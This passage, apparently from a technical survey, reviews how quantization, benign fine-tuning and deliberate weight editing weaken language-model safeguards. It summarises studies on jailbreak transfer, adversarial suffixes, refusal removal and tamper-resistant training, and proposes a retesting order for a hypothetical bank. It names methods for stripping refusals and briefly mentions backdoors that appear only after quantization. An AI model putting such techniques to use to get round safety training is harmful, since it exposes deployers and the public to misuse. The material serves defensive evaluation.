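Suppose attacks developed on other companies' models succeed on 35% of requests against the stand-ins, and attacks developed on the candidate succeed on 65%. Publishing the candidate then raises the attack success rate by 30 percentage points. If last year's version is already public and attacks developed on it succeed on 60% of requests, publishing the new one adds only five points, though most attacks succeed either way. Hong and colleagues advise treating a server model as insecure once a compressed version of it has been released.

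The developer should also record the number of queries, because two sources can both reach 100% success while one needs 14 queries and the other 3,000. It should also count how many prompts work on every stand-in. Two sets of prompts with the same average success rate can differ in this count, and a prompt that works on every stand-in could probably be used against many deployers on the same day.

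Testers should also try all the public versions together, since an attacker can combine them. Hong and colleagues leave open whether a series of slightly different releases adds to the risk or defeats their defence, so the developer needs to repeat the measurement with each new version.

If the added risk is high, the developer can train the public model separately from the private ones, or use unpairing and measure again. It can also publish the model anyway and tell deployers the transfer rate, so that a bank knows to require confirmation before any tool moves money.

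## Retesting after compression or fine-tuning

The hypothetical bank fine-tunes and compresses its assistant for ordinary business reasons and doesn't want to weaken it. But either step can undo some of the developer's hardening. The assistant may still do its usual work as well as before, or better, so the bank won't notice the loss unless it tests for it.

### Small changes to a linear classifier

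The linear classifier from earlier has weights 1.3 and −0.7 and gives the input (1, 0.4) a score of 1.02. An attacker who moves each coordinate by ε = 0.5 can lower that score by 0.5 × (1.3 + 0.7) = 1, to 0.02. Changing the weights can therefore lower the score under attack either by lowering the clean score or by increasing the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table shows how some ordinary changes affect this input.

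| Change | Weights | Clean score | Worst score at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3, −0.7 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Rounding to whole numbers | 1, −1 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Rounding to the nearest half | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Pruning the smaller weight | 1.3, 0 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5, −1.0 | 1.10 | −0.15 |

All five versions answer correctly when nobody attacks, so an accuracy test on this input can't tell them apart.

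Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Rounding to whole numbers leaves the combined size of the weights at 2.0, so the attack succeeds only because rounding moves the clean score closer to zero. Rounding to the nearest half happens to help. Rounding errors have no preferred direction, so they can raise or lower the score on a given input.

Pruning removes weights, usually the smallest. Here it makes the classifier harder to attack but stops it from using the second coordinate. The score for the input (0.3, 1) changes from −0.31 ("no") to 0.39 ("yes").

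Fine-tuning on ordinary examples rewards whatever raises the clean score, with no penalty if the worst score under attack falls. In the invented case above, the clean score rises a little, but the larger weights let the attacker lower the score further, and the worst score turns negative.

In a real model, rounding changes each weight only slightly. A typical 4-bit method gives each group of 128 weights its own set of 16 values to round to. If the weights in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart and no weight moves by more than 0.025. With 8 bits, no weight moves by more than about 0.0015. But rounding affects billions of weights at once, and hardening may depend on differences this small.

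### Networks that are easy to prune

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied classifiers in which a few neurons, or a few directions in each layer, account for most of the magnitude of the weights. A deployer can save money by deleting the rest with little loss of accuracy, but the same concentration also helps an attacker.

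Suppose one layer multiplies signals in each of four directions by 1, and another multiplies signals in one direction by 2 and ignores the other three. By the usual measure (the square root of the sum of the squared multipliers), both layers have a size of 2. An input change of length 0.1 still has length 0.1 after the first layer, whichever way it points. After the second layer, the change has length 0.2 if the attacker aims it along the one active direction.

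For a layer with h directions, of which k dominate equally and the rest contribute nothing, Barsbey and colleagues' limit on this amplification is

√h / k × the size of the layer

Halving the number of dominant directions doubles the limit on amplification. The true amplification may grow more slowly. In the example, it rises from 1 to 2 while the limit rises from 1 to 4. Amplification also multiplies from layer to layer, but only to the extent that the sensitive directions align, which the theory corrects for.

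Barsbey and colleagues found the predicted weakness regardless of how the concentration arose, and the weakness persisted through adversarial training and transfer to new tasks. A network that its developer trained to be easy to prune can therefore be vulnerable before the deployer removes anything, which makes pruning partly the developer's problem. They also cite work in which moderate pruning improved robustness but heavy pruning reduced it. Their own study covers pruning and related methods that simplify whole layers. It doesn't cover quantization or test refusals in chat models.

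### A chat model in fewer bits

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested quantization on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They compared the 16-bit original with 8-bit and 4-bit versions (INT8 and INT4) and with AWQ, a method that tries to protect the weights that most affect the output. Each figure comes from 300 prompts.

| Version | Explicit instructions followed | Real users' requests handled | Deceptive requests carried out | Unsafe requests fulfilled |
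|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 83.3% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| INT8 | 80.3% | 62.7% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| INT4 | 82.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

The INT4 version followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original, but its rate of carrying out the deceptive requests was 11 percentage points higher. A deployer that tested only how well it followed explicit instructions would have approved it.

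Agnihotri and colleagues give no confidence intervals and didn't repeat the tests with different random seeds. With 300 prompts, a difference between two rates near 50% is uncertain by about eight points either way, and a difference between two rates near 15% by about six. So the rise in deception is probably real, but the changes in the last column could all be due to chance. A second test on 426 unsafe requests is better evidence, since the INT4 version complied with 44.1% of them and the original with 35.9%. The original's rate differs so much between the two tests (14.7% and 35.9%) mainly because a different judge scored the answers.

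Results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B could be misread in another way. When the model was compressed to 4 bits, the share of unsafe requests it was counted as fulfilling rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but some of those answers were probably nonsense. A simple check for repeated phrases marked 42% of its answers as incoherent, up from 3%, and its success at programming problems fell from 41% to 9%. Multiple-choice tests largely failed to detect this decline because the model only had to rank the answers it was given, and its score on one truthfulness test rose.

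The team also searched for a single suffix that would jailbreak the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B and leave the 16-bit version refusing. The search took three hours on four A100 GPUs. On requests that it hadn't used in the search, the suffix lowered the original's compliance from 35.9% to 32.6% and raised the INT4 version's from 44.1% to 46.2%. This is a weak attack. It mostly changed how answers began: a cruder judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted 80% of the INT4 answers as compliant. Still, a developer that tried the suffix on the 16-bit model would have dismissed it as harmless. (A dishonest supplier can also plant behaviour that appears only after quantization, which is a separate risk.)

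### Code models that seemed to gain

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave programming problems to 12 models with between 350 million and 33 billion parameters, before and after quantization. They then altered the text of each problem by capitalising a few random letters, swapping in synonyms, or translating it into German and back. In 51.59% of the comparisons the quantized model lost less accuracy than the original, and in 42.86% it lost more.

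Those percentages correspond to 65 and 54 of 126 comparisons, with seven ties. The overall tally is poor evidence that quantization helps. If quantization made no difference on average, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, and the comparisons aren't independent, because some use the same problems with stricter tests.

After quantization, models with 1 to 3 billion parameters mostly became more robust and those with over 7 billion mostly became less robust, though there were many exceptions. Llama models, for example, did worse in 15 of 18 comparisons on one set of problems, regardless of size.

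The scoring also favours weaker models. Fang and colleagues divide the original model's loss of accuracy by the quantized model's, and count any result above 1 as a gain for quantization. If rewording the problems lowers the original model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and the quantized model's from 50% to 42%, the score is 10/8 = 1.25. The quantized model counts as more robust, although it solves fewer of the reworded problems.

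### Why the quantization results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different attacks and measures. Fang and colleagues used random changes and measured whether the code worked, while Agnihotri and colleagues measured whether a model refused. A model can write correct code without any safety training, so the first result doesn't predict the second.

Random changes are also far weaker than deliberately chosen ones. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, changing every value in the worst direction lowered the score by 0.96. When the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by less than 0.02.

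Retest results also depend on which model the attacker used to develop the attack. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that quantization can make a model more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to direct ones. This makes sense because rounding disturbs an attack tuned to the original weights, but not one tuned on the quantized model. A bank that only replays the developer's old attacks may therefore wrongly conclude that compression made its assistant safer.

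The same paper reports that moderate compression may improve resistance to jailbreaks while heavy compression reduces it, and that results vary more between methods for smaller models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) similarly cites earlier work showing that compression can weaken refusals or accidentally strengthen them. Nobody can yet predict which effect compression will have on a deployer's model.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

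Researchers working on image classifiers encountered this problem first. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues adapted hardened networks to new tasks. When they kept the hardened layers fixed and trained only a new final layer, the new classifier inherited the old one's robustness, because the fixed layers still picked out features that were hard to manipulate. Retraining the whole network on ordinary images could reduce this robustness, but they could preserve it by also training the new network to keep its internal features close to the old one's.

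In 2023 Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in chat models. Fine-tuning a model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers was enough to break its safeguards. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets such as Alpaca also weakened them. Researchers still use Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, to test the effect.

Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a model's resistance to attacks while leaving its other skills almost untouched. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 75.4%. For two versions with other safety training, the same fine-tuning raised the rate from 0% to 59.6% and 85.7%. The models' science and news knowledge declined much less. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern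 in models that take speech. Harmless training raised jailbreak success against Kimi-Audio by 53 percentage points but lowered its score on a reasoning test by only five points.

Other experiments found much smaller losses. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, trained several chat models on school maths problems and attacked them with plain harmful requests and three automated jailbreak methods. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, put Llama 2 7B through their own safety training, after which it gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on different harmless data.

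| Study | Starting model | Harmless training data | Attack success or unsafe answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 100 general instructions | 75.4% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, own safety training | 100 requests for lists | 69.7% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, own safety training | 52,000 general instructions | 32.3% |
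| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Maths problems | 20.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Maths problems | 5.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Maths problems | 3.6% |

### What separates mild losses from severe ones

The training data matters. The 100 list requests came from the same collection as the 52,000 general instructions, yet they did over twice as much damage. They also did slightly more damage than 100 openly harmful examples, which raised the unsafe share to 64%. Hsiung and colleagues picked the list requests because they resemble one another, and think the model overfits to such uniform data. That should worry a bank whose training chats all follow much the same script.

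The length and intensity of training probably matter too, because a low learning rate and a single pass through the data change the weights less. Tan and colleagues, whose transfer attacks the previous section described, trained their models this way, and the models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Kim and colleagues chose each learning rate to balance task accuracy against safety, which would tend to keep attack success rates down. They don't report the rates before fine-tuning alongside these results, so although Qwen was still hard to attack, with a success rate of 3.6%, we can't tell from them how much robustness it had lost.

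The starting model also makes a difference. In another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning left a version of Llama 2 7B with a 53.8% attack success rate. The rate for Meta's own chat version was 20.8%. The first model, which they describe only as "safety-tuned", may have had less thorough safety training.

Finally, whether a model counts as safe depends on the measure. Most of the jailbreaks prepared on the original models still worked on the models Tan and colleagues derived from them. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer doesn't begin with a refusal phrase, while Hsiung and colleagues use a model to judge whether the answer is unsafe. The choice of data is the only factor these experiments isolate, so they can't show how much each of the others contributes.

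### When the new data resembles the safety data

Hsiung and colleagues' main hypothesis is that how well a model's safety training survives fine-tuning depends on how closely the deployer's training data resembles the developer's safety data. They measured the similarity of two examples by the cosine between the model's internal activations on them. They trained one model on the 5,000 safety examples most like the later fine-tuning task, one on the 5,000 least like it, and one on a random 5,000.

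After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 44.7% of answers were unsafe for the most similar set, 41.3% for the random set and 39.7% for the least similar set. The largest gap in any of the paper's experiments was about 10 percentage points. The effect has exceptions, although the paper describes it as consistent. For example, the least similar set did worst when the later training data was openly harmful.

If each test used 300 requests, as most of the percentages imply, a five-point gap is within sampling error. Similarity probably has some effect, since the gap runs in the same direction for two model sizes, but it explains a small part of a rise of more than 30 points. The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much, since training on all 7,774 safety examples lowered the figure after fine-tuning on Alpaca to 32.3%.

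Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several versions of a model and give each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's fine-tuning data. The customer can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the developer's safety data. The researchers prefer to keep that data private, since an attacker could use it to design a more damaging training set.

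### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Laboratory fine-tuning may not represent what deployers do. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had made and published. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability, then compared it with the official chat model from the same family.

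On average, eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B lost 4.9 points of safety and 9.5 points of general ability. Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B lost no safety on average, but their willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 20 points. One of them, built for calling software functions, gained 18 points of safety but lost 30 points of willingness. A deployer who checked only its safety score would mistake excessive refusal for an improvement.

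The Llama average includes the base model, which predates Meta's chat training and so isn't a fine-tune of the chat model. Without it, the average safety loss falls to about 3.1 points. The panel also includes a model from which somebody deliberately removed the refusals, and its safety score was only 1.9 points below the official model's. That suggests the score isn't very sensitive to refusals, at least in models this small.

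The judging was also noisy. Three models voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand, so their averages don't estimate the loss across all published fine-tunes. The study is better evidence that results vary between models. Individual Llama models ranged from 17 points less safe than the official version to six points safer, so a deployer has to test the one it plans to use.

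### Remedies during and after fine-tuning

A deployer can mix safety examples into its training data, restrict which parts of the model may change, or repair the model after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues compared nine such methods. The table gives attack success rates, then maths accuracy, for seven rows of their results, including fine-tuning with none of these methods.

| Remedy | What it does | Llama 2 7B Chat | Qwen2.5 7B |
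|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.8%, 41.2% | 3.6%, 67.3% |
| SafeInstr | Mixes in safety examples | 13.6%, 38.4% | 6.7%, 67.7% |
| Lisa | Alternates between safety and task training | 10.0%, 14.4% | 4.2%, 70.9% |
| SN-Tune | Freezes neurons linked to safety | 27.2%, 39.0% | 37.6%, 69.5% |
| WSR-Tune | Freezes directions linked to safety | 6.9%, 39.0% | 2.7%, 70.8% |
| SafeDelta | Keeps only part of the weight change | 5.6%, 19.8% | 3.8%, 66.9% |
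| RESTA | Adds a stored safety adjustment | 10.6%, 36.9% | 1.8%, 66.9% |

Some of these remedies do more harm than good. Lisa and SafeDelta made Llama 2 safer but removed half or more of the maths ability that the fine-tuning was meant to provide. SafeInstr made Qwen slightly less safe than plain fine-tuning, after which few attacks had succeeded.

The simplest remedy is to mix in safety examples, which requires a suitable set of them and a little extra training. Hsiung and colleagues added 3% safety examples to a set of 16,000 chat summaries, which cut unsafe answers from 29.7% to 2.7% without hurting the summaries. With Alpaca, the same share cut unsafe answers only from 32.3% to 21.7%. A variant called BEA, which teaches the model to link a phrase with safe behaviour, reached 3.7% on Alpaca, but the deployer has to add the phrase to every prompt and keep it secret. Neither test used adaptive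 attacks. When Tan and colleagues mixed in refusals, their jailbreak's success rate fell by only three points.

WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues' own method, restricts the weight updates. It starts from the idea that safety behaviour is spread across many weights, so freezing individual weights misses much of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and collect the activations H that enter each layer.
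2. Find the main directions U in those activations by decomposing H·Hᵀ into U·Σ·Uᵀ.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights W in terms of those directions, as W·U. This doesn't change what the layer computes.
4. Freeze the 10% of the rewritten weights that most affect the refusals, and fine-tune the rest.

Freezing the most important weights reduces successful attacks more than rewriting them does. Attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time without a remedy, 9.2% when the team froze those weights in their original form, and 6.9% with the full method, which also rewrites them. Maths accuracy was 40.4% with freezing alone and 39.0% with the full method. The method needs safety data and one extra calculation before training begins.

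Repair afterwards suits a deployer that has a fine-tuned model but not the data or budget to train it again. Han and Takahashi's method finds a direction v that separates the official chat model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. It then changes certain weights in the fine-tuned model to

W + λ·v·(vᵀ·W)

With λ = 0.2, this increases the component of a layer's output along v by 20%. Finding v takes a minute or two on one GPU, and the same patch fits every model from the same family. On the eight Llama models, the patch raised average safety by 8.5 points and lowered compliance with harmless requests by 2.1. RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points and slightly increased compliance. SafetyLock, which adjusts the activations while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but cut compliance almost in half, from 30.0 to 16.2.

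A bank that already plans to quantize a model might restore its safety in the same step. *Q-realign* (2026) proposes a way to do this without further fine-tuning. This would be convenient, but a test run before quantization would not show the effect of the repair.

None of these comparisons includes an attack designed to defeat the remedy. Han and Takahashi used fixed prompts and made no claim about adaptive attacks. Kim and colleagues used general-purpose jailbreak methods, which are a harder test, but they didn't try to exploit the weights that WSR-Tune leaves free to change. Circuit breakers also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them directly.

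### A retest order for the bank

The bank should test the model as it arrives, again after fine-tuning, and again after quantization. If it tests only the finished assistant, it may find a problem but won't know which step caused it. With θ₀ for the weights as received, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones and θ₂ for the quantized ones, the total change in risk splits into

R(θ₂, S) − R(θ₀, S) = [ R(θ₁, S) − R(θ₀, S) ] + [ R(θ₂, S) − R(θ₁, S) ]

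In the earlier invented example, attacks succeeded 10% of the time at handover and 25% after both changes. The bank's results might look like this:

| Version | Ordinary requests handled | Plain harmful requests answered | Fresh attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 88% | 1% | 10% |
| After fine-tuning | 95% | 3% | 22% |
| After quantization to 4 bits | 94% | 4% | 25% |

Fine-tuning caused 12 of the 15 points, so the bank should first try a lower learning rate, fewer passes or one of the remedies. Using 8 bits instead of 4 would probably recover three points at most. If the bank changes the fine-tuning, it has to quantize and test the model again, because a model with weaker safeguards may also lose more from rounding.

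All the columns are necessary, because the first alone would suggest that the project had gone well. The second can also give false reassurance. Kim and colleagues' SN-Tune version of Llama 2 7B refused every plain harmful request but complied 45% of the time when an automated method reworded the requests as persuasive appeals. The ordinary requests should include harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a customer asking how card fraud works, to catch a model that has begun to refuse too much.

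A fresh test runs a new search for attacks against each version of the model. Old attacks are worth replaying because they take little effort, but they tend to make a model whose weights have changed look more robust than it is. The search against the final version should use the quantized weights. Testers can't calculate gradients through some 4-bit software, but Agnihotri and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding the weights to 4 bits and storing the results in 16-bit form, which gave them a copy with identical values.

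Most of the studies above measured only refusals, so the bank also needs a test for prompt injection. At every stage, the testers should plant instructions in payment references and count how often the assistant follows them, using the bank's own prompt format and mock account tools.

The same judge should score all three versions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used several judges and warns that their absolute rates aren't interchangeable. It also treats reasoning mode as a possible cause of changes in safety even when the weights stay the same, so the bank should test the model in the mode its customers will encounter.

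Using the same requests in each test makes small losses of robustness easier to detect. Suppose 30 of 300 attacks succeed before a change and 45 after it. If the two tests used different requests, the rise of five percentage points would be uncertain by about 5.3 points either way. If they used the same requests, and 20 attacks newly succeeded while five stopped working, the uncertainty would fall to about 3.2 points and the loss would be clear. This method works for fixed requests and replayed attacks. For a fresh search, testers can keep the same targets and budget and compare how many targets the search succeeds on.

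The bank needs to repeat the last two stages whenever it fine-tunes again or changes how it compresses the model, and all three when the developer supplies a new version. A bank without its own testers could start with the two cheaper columns and stop if the model fails either. But it shouldn't connect the assistant to payments until somebody has attacked the final weights.

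## Preparing for deliberate removal of safeguards

Some people download a model in order to strip out its safeguards, unlike the invented bank, which loses some of its assistant's safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes. Training against hostile inputs doesn't stop these people, because they can edit the weights until the model no longer refuses. A developer that publishes weights can try to make this editing harder, keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or find out before release how much harm a stripped version could do.

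### Editing the model instead of the input

Hardening lowers R(θ, S), the risk from an attacker who changes the input while the weights θ stay fixed. The hardened linear classifier from earlier has weights 1.3 and 0, so an attacker has to move the first coordinate of the input (1, 0.4) by at least 1 to overturn the "yes". Someone who can edit the weights can change 1.3 to −1.3, and the classifier then answers "no" to the unaltered input.

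A language model's refusals are similarly vulnerable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that models learn a lot of harmful knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, so an attacker often only has to remove the refusals. Financial Times reporters did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

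Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make that costly. If e is an edit to the weights, E is the set of edits an attacker can afford and H measures how harmful the edited model is, the developer wants

min over θ of { max over e in E of H(e(θ)) }

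while keeping the model useful. This is adversarial training with edits to the weights in place of changes to the input.

### How many stripped models people have published

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of Hugging Face repositories (published project pages) connected with removing safeguards. 10a Labs, an AI security company, found 12,360 of them for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original stripped models, 8,164 held compressed copies of them, and the rest held merged models and harmful datasets.

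The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after someone released software in late 2025 that automates the work. These figures count repositories, not distinct sets of weights, and a language model sorted them, so some are probably in the wrong category.

News reports give other totals. WBJB's NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* and Stokel-Walker's (2026) *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* also cover Hugging Face. The Irish Times quotes the maker of one safeguard-removal program.

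| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| WBJB | May | Models stripped by one technique | Over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May | Models made with one program, by its maker's account | Over 3,500 |
| Stokel-Walker | July | Models tagged as stripped | Over 6,500 |

The totals overlap, so they can't be added together, and not all of them can be compared over time. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the site, evidently using a different definition. The clearest trend is in the NPR figures, since the same technique accounted for only about 600 models in 2024.

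Taking down an original does little once others have copied it. On average, each original in the 10a Labs data has 2.4 compressed copies, often under other people's accounts. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found that similar models remained.

None of these counts measures harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend models with their safeguards removed, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and security researchers have uses for a model that never refuses.

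### TAR: rehearsing the attack during training

Ordinary safety training measures how the model behaves before anyone tampers with it. Suppose one model complies with 1% of harmful requests at release and 80% after an attacker fine-tunes it, while another complies with 3% and then 20%. Ordinary training favours the first. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025, favours the second. Each round of training has four steps:

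1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Change the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave a copy that prefers refusals.
4. Train the original on harmless text as well, and keep its activations on that text close to what they were.

Let a be a simulated attack and a(θ) the weights it produces. P is a loss that falls as a model comes to prefer the refusal r to the harmful answer t. TAR minimises

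average over attacks a of [ P(a(θ); r, t) ] + λ · [ L(θ; u) + ‖h_θ(u) − h₀(u)‖² ]

Here u is harmless text, L is the ordinary loss, h₀ and h_θ are the activations before and after training, and λ is the weight given to harmless text. The first term includes only attacks the developer simulates, so TAR averages over a small sample of E, whereas the ideal objective would take the worst case over all of E.

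### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts that an attacker will fine-tune the model and tries to make the result useless. It arranges the weights so that a step towards better harmful answers is also a step towards worse answers in general. The loss, as Kuo and colleagues give it, is

cos(∇L(θ; t), ∇L(θ; u)) − log L(θ; t) + λ · L(θ; r)

The first term is the cosine between the gradients for harmful answers and for ordinary text, which training pushes towards −1. The second term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, and the third keeps it refusing.

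For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of its loss is (3, 4) on harmful answers and (−4, −3) on ordinary text, for a cosine similarity of −0.96. An attacker who takes a gradient descent step on harmful answers with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on those answers by about 0.25, but raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.24. After many such steps, the model no longer refuses, but it has also lost most of its usefulness.

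The trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Editing the weights in some other way may never trigger it.

### TamperBench: attackers who tune their attacks

Designers of tamper-resistant models often report that their models withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues which found that such defences withstood several hundred steps at best when other teams tested them. One reason is that designers may test against a single attack with fixed settings.

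Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of nine attacks and 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test. Without that rule, some attacks produced models that seemed very harmful but had lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18%.

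Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. TAR did best, with a worst case 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But this gain was small, and TAR had cut the model's exam score before any attack by more than half, from 45% to about 18%.

Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86.

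The defences were more useful against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences to resist an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence brought the score below 0.82. Booster might therefore help a deployer whose training data accidentally contains a few bad examples, but it fails against someone determined to remove the safeguards.

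### Simulating longer attacks

TAR has to simulate a fresh attack for every update, which limits how long each attack can be. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a way around this, called PATCHER. It runs one attack for 300 steps, records the total change in the weights, Δ, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 defence updates. Each update lowers

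α · L(θ + Δ; r) + (1 − α) · L(θ; r)

The first term trains the model to refuse even after the recorded change, and the second trains it to refuse without the change. The researchers set α to 0.5 and repeated the cycle 15 times. The whole process took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

They then attacked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table shows how many requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, each version fulfilled afterwards.

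| Harmful data in the attack | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used in PATCHER's training | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The paper's headline 67.5% reduction is the relative fall from 56.0% to 18.2%. Against Toxic-DPO, the fall is less than five percentage points, which could be chance given how much the results varied between runs. PATCHER also gave less protection as the attacker's dataset grew. This resembles the ring attacks on KataGo, where training on some attacks did not reliably protect against related ones.

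The defence was weak when the simulated attacks had 50 steps, improved quickly as they lengthened to 300, and gained less beyond that. The model still learned maths from fine-tuning about as well as an ordinary one, which matters to deployers like the bank. It also resisted jailbreaks better, with GCG's success rate falling from 53.5% to 15.0%, so training against edits to the weights may also protect against some hostile inputs.

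In this study, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, but it gave some protection in TamperBench. The two studies used different models and attacks, and this one was promoting its own method. A developer would need to test TAR on its own model to know how it behaves there.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

TAR, SEAM and PATCHER all simulate or anticipate fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested TAR and SEAM against two attacks that involve none. One edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and the other changes only how the model begins its answer. The direct edit did far more damage to Llama 3.1 8B. These are the attack success rates before and after it on three sets of harmful requests, with the model's score on the MMLU exam before the attack:

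| Version | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 68.0% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% | 63.0% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% or 68% | 29% → 33% or 77% | 47.4% |

The paper gives two figures for TAR on AdvBench and HarmBench. Its main results put the HarmBench rate at 33%, but its analysis of smaller attacks gives 77% for what it describes as the same full search. The higher figure is more believable because the same analysis reports 66% for a random fifth of the search. The difference matters because 33% would mean TAR had almost completely withstood the edit on HarmBench.

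All these rates are for an attacker who makes 96 edited versions of the model and succeeds if any of them answers, so the judge has 96 chances to make a mistake on each request. If it wrongly marked 1% of answers as successes at random, it would count 62% of requests as successes even if every attack had failed. Such errors can't explain the result for SEAM, because five versions, chosen on separate requests, were enough to reach 90% on HarmBench. A single chosen version reached only 8% on HarmBench but 84% on AdvBench.

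As its design would suggest, SEAM's trap did not stop the direct edit, and the edited model's exam score fell by only 1.5 points. TAR resisted the edit better, but the TAR model had lost about 20 points on the exam before the attack.

Kuo and colleagues' defence, ART, applies the direct edit to a copy of the model during training and makes the edited copy worse at producing harmful answers. A developer can use it alone or on top of another defence. The table shows how often the edit succeeded on BeaverTails requests with and without ART.

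| Starting point | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 93% → 49% | 99% → 65% |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 98% → 78% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 83% → 67% |

The Llama figures come from a different judge, which is presumably why TAR starts at 83% here rather than 26%. The gains range from 16 to 44 percentage points, but the edit still worked about half the time or more. On the ordinary Gemma model, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%. ART alone did not protect Llama against fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR lowered that to 43%.

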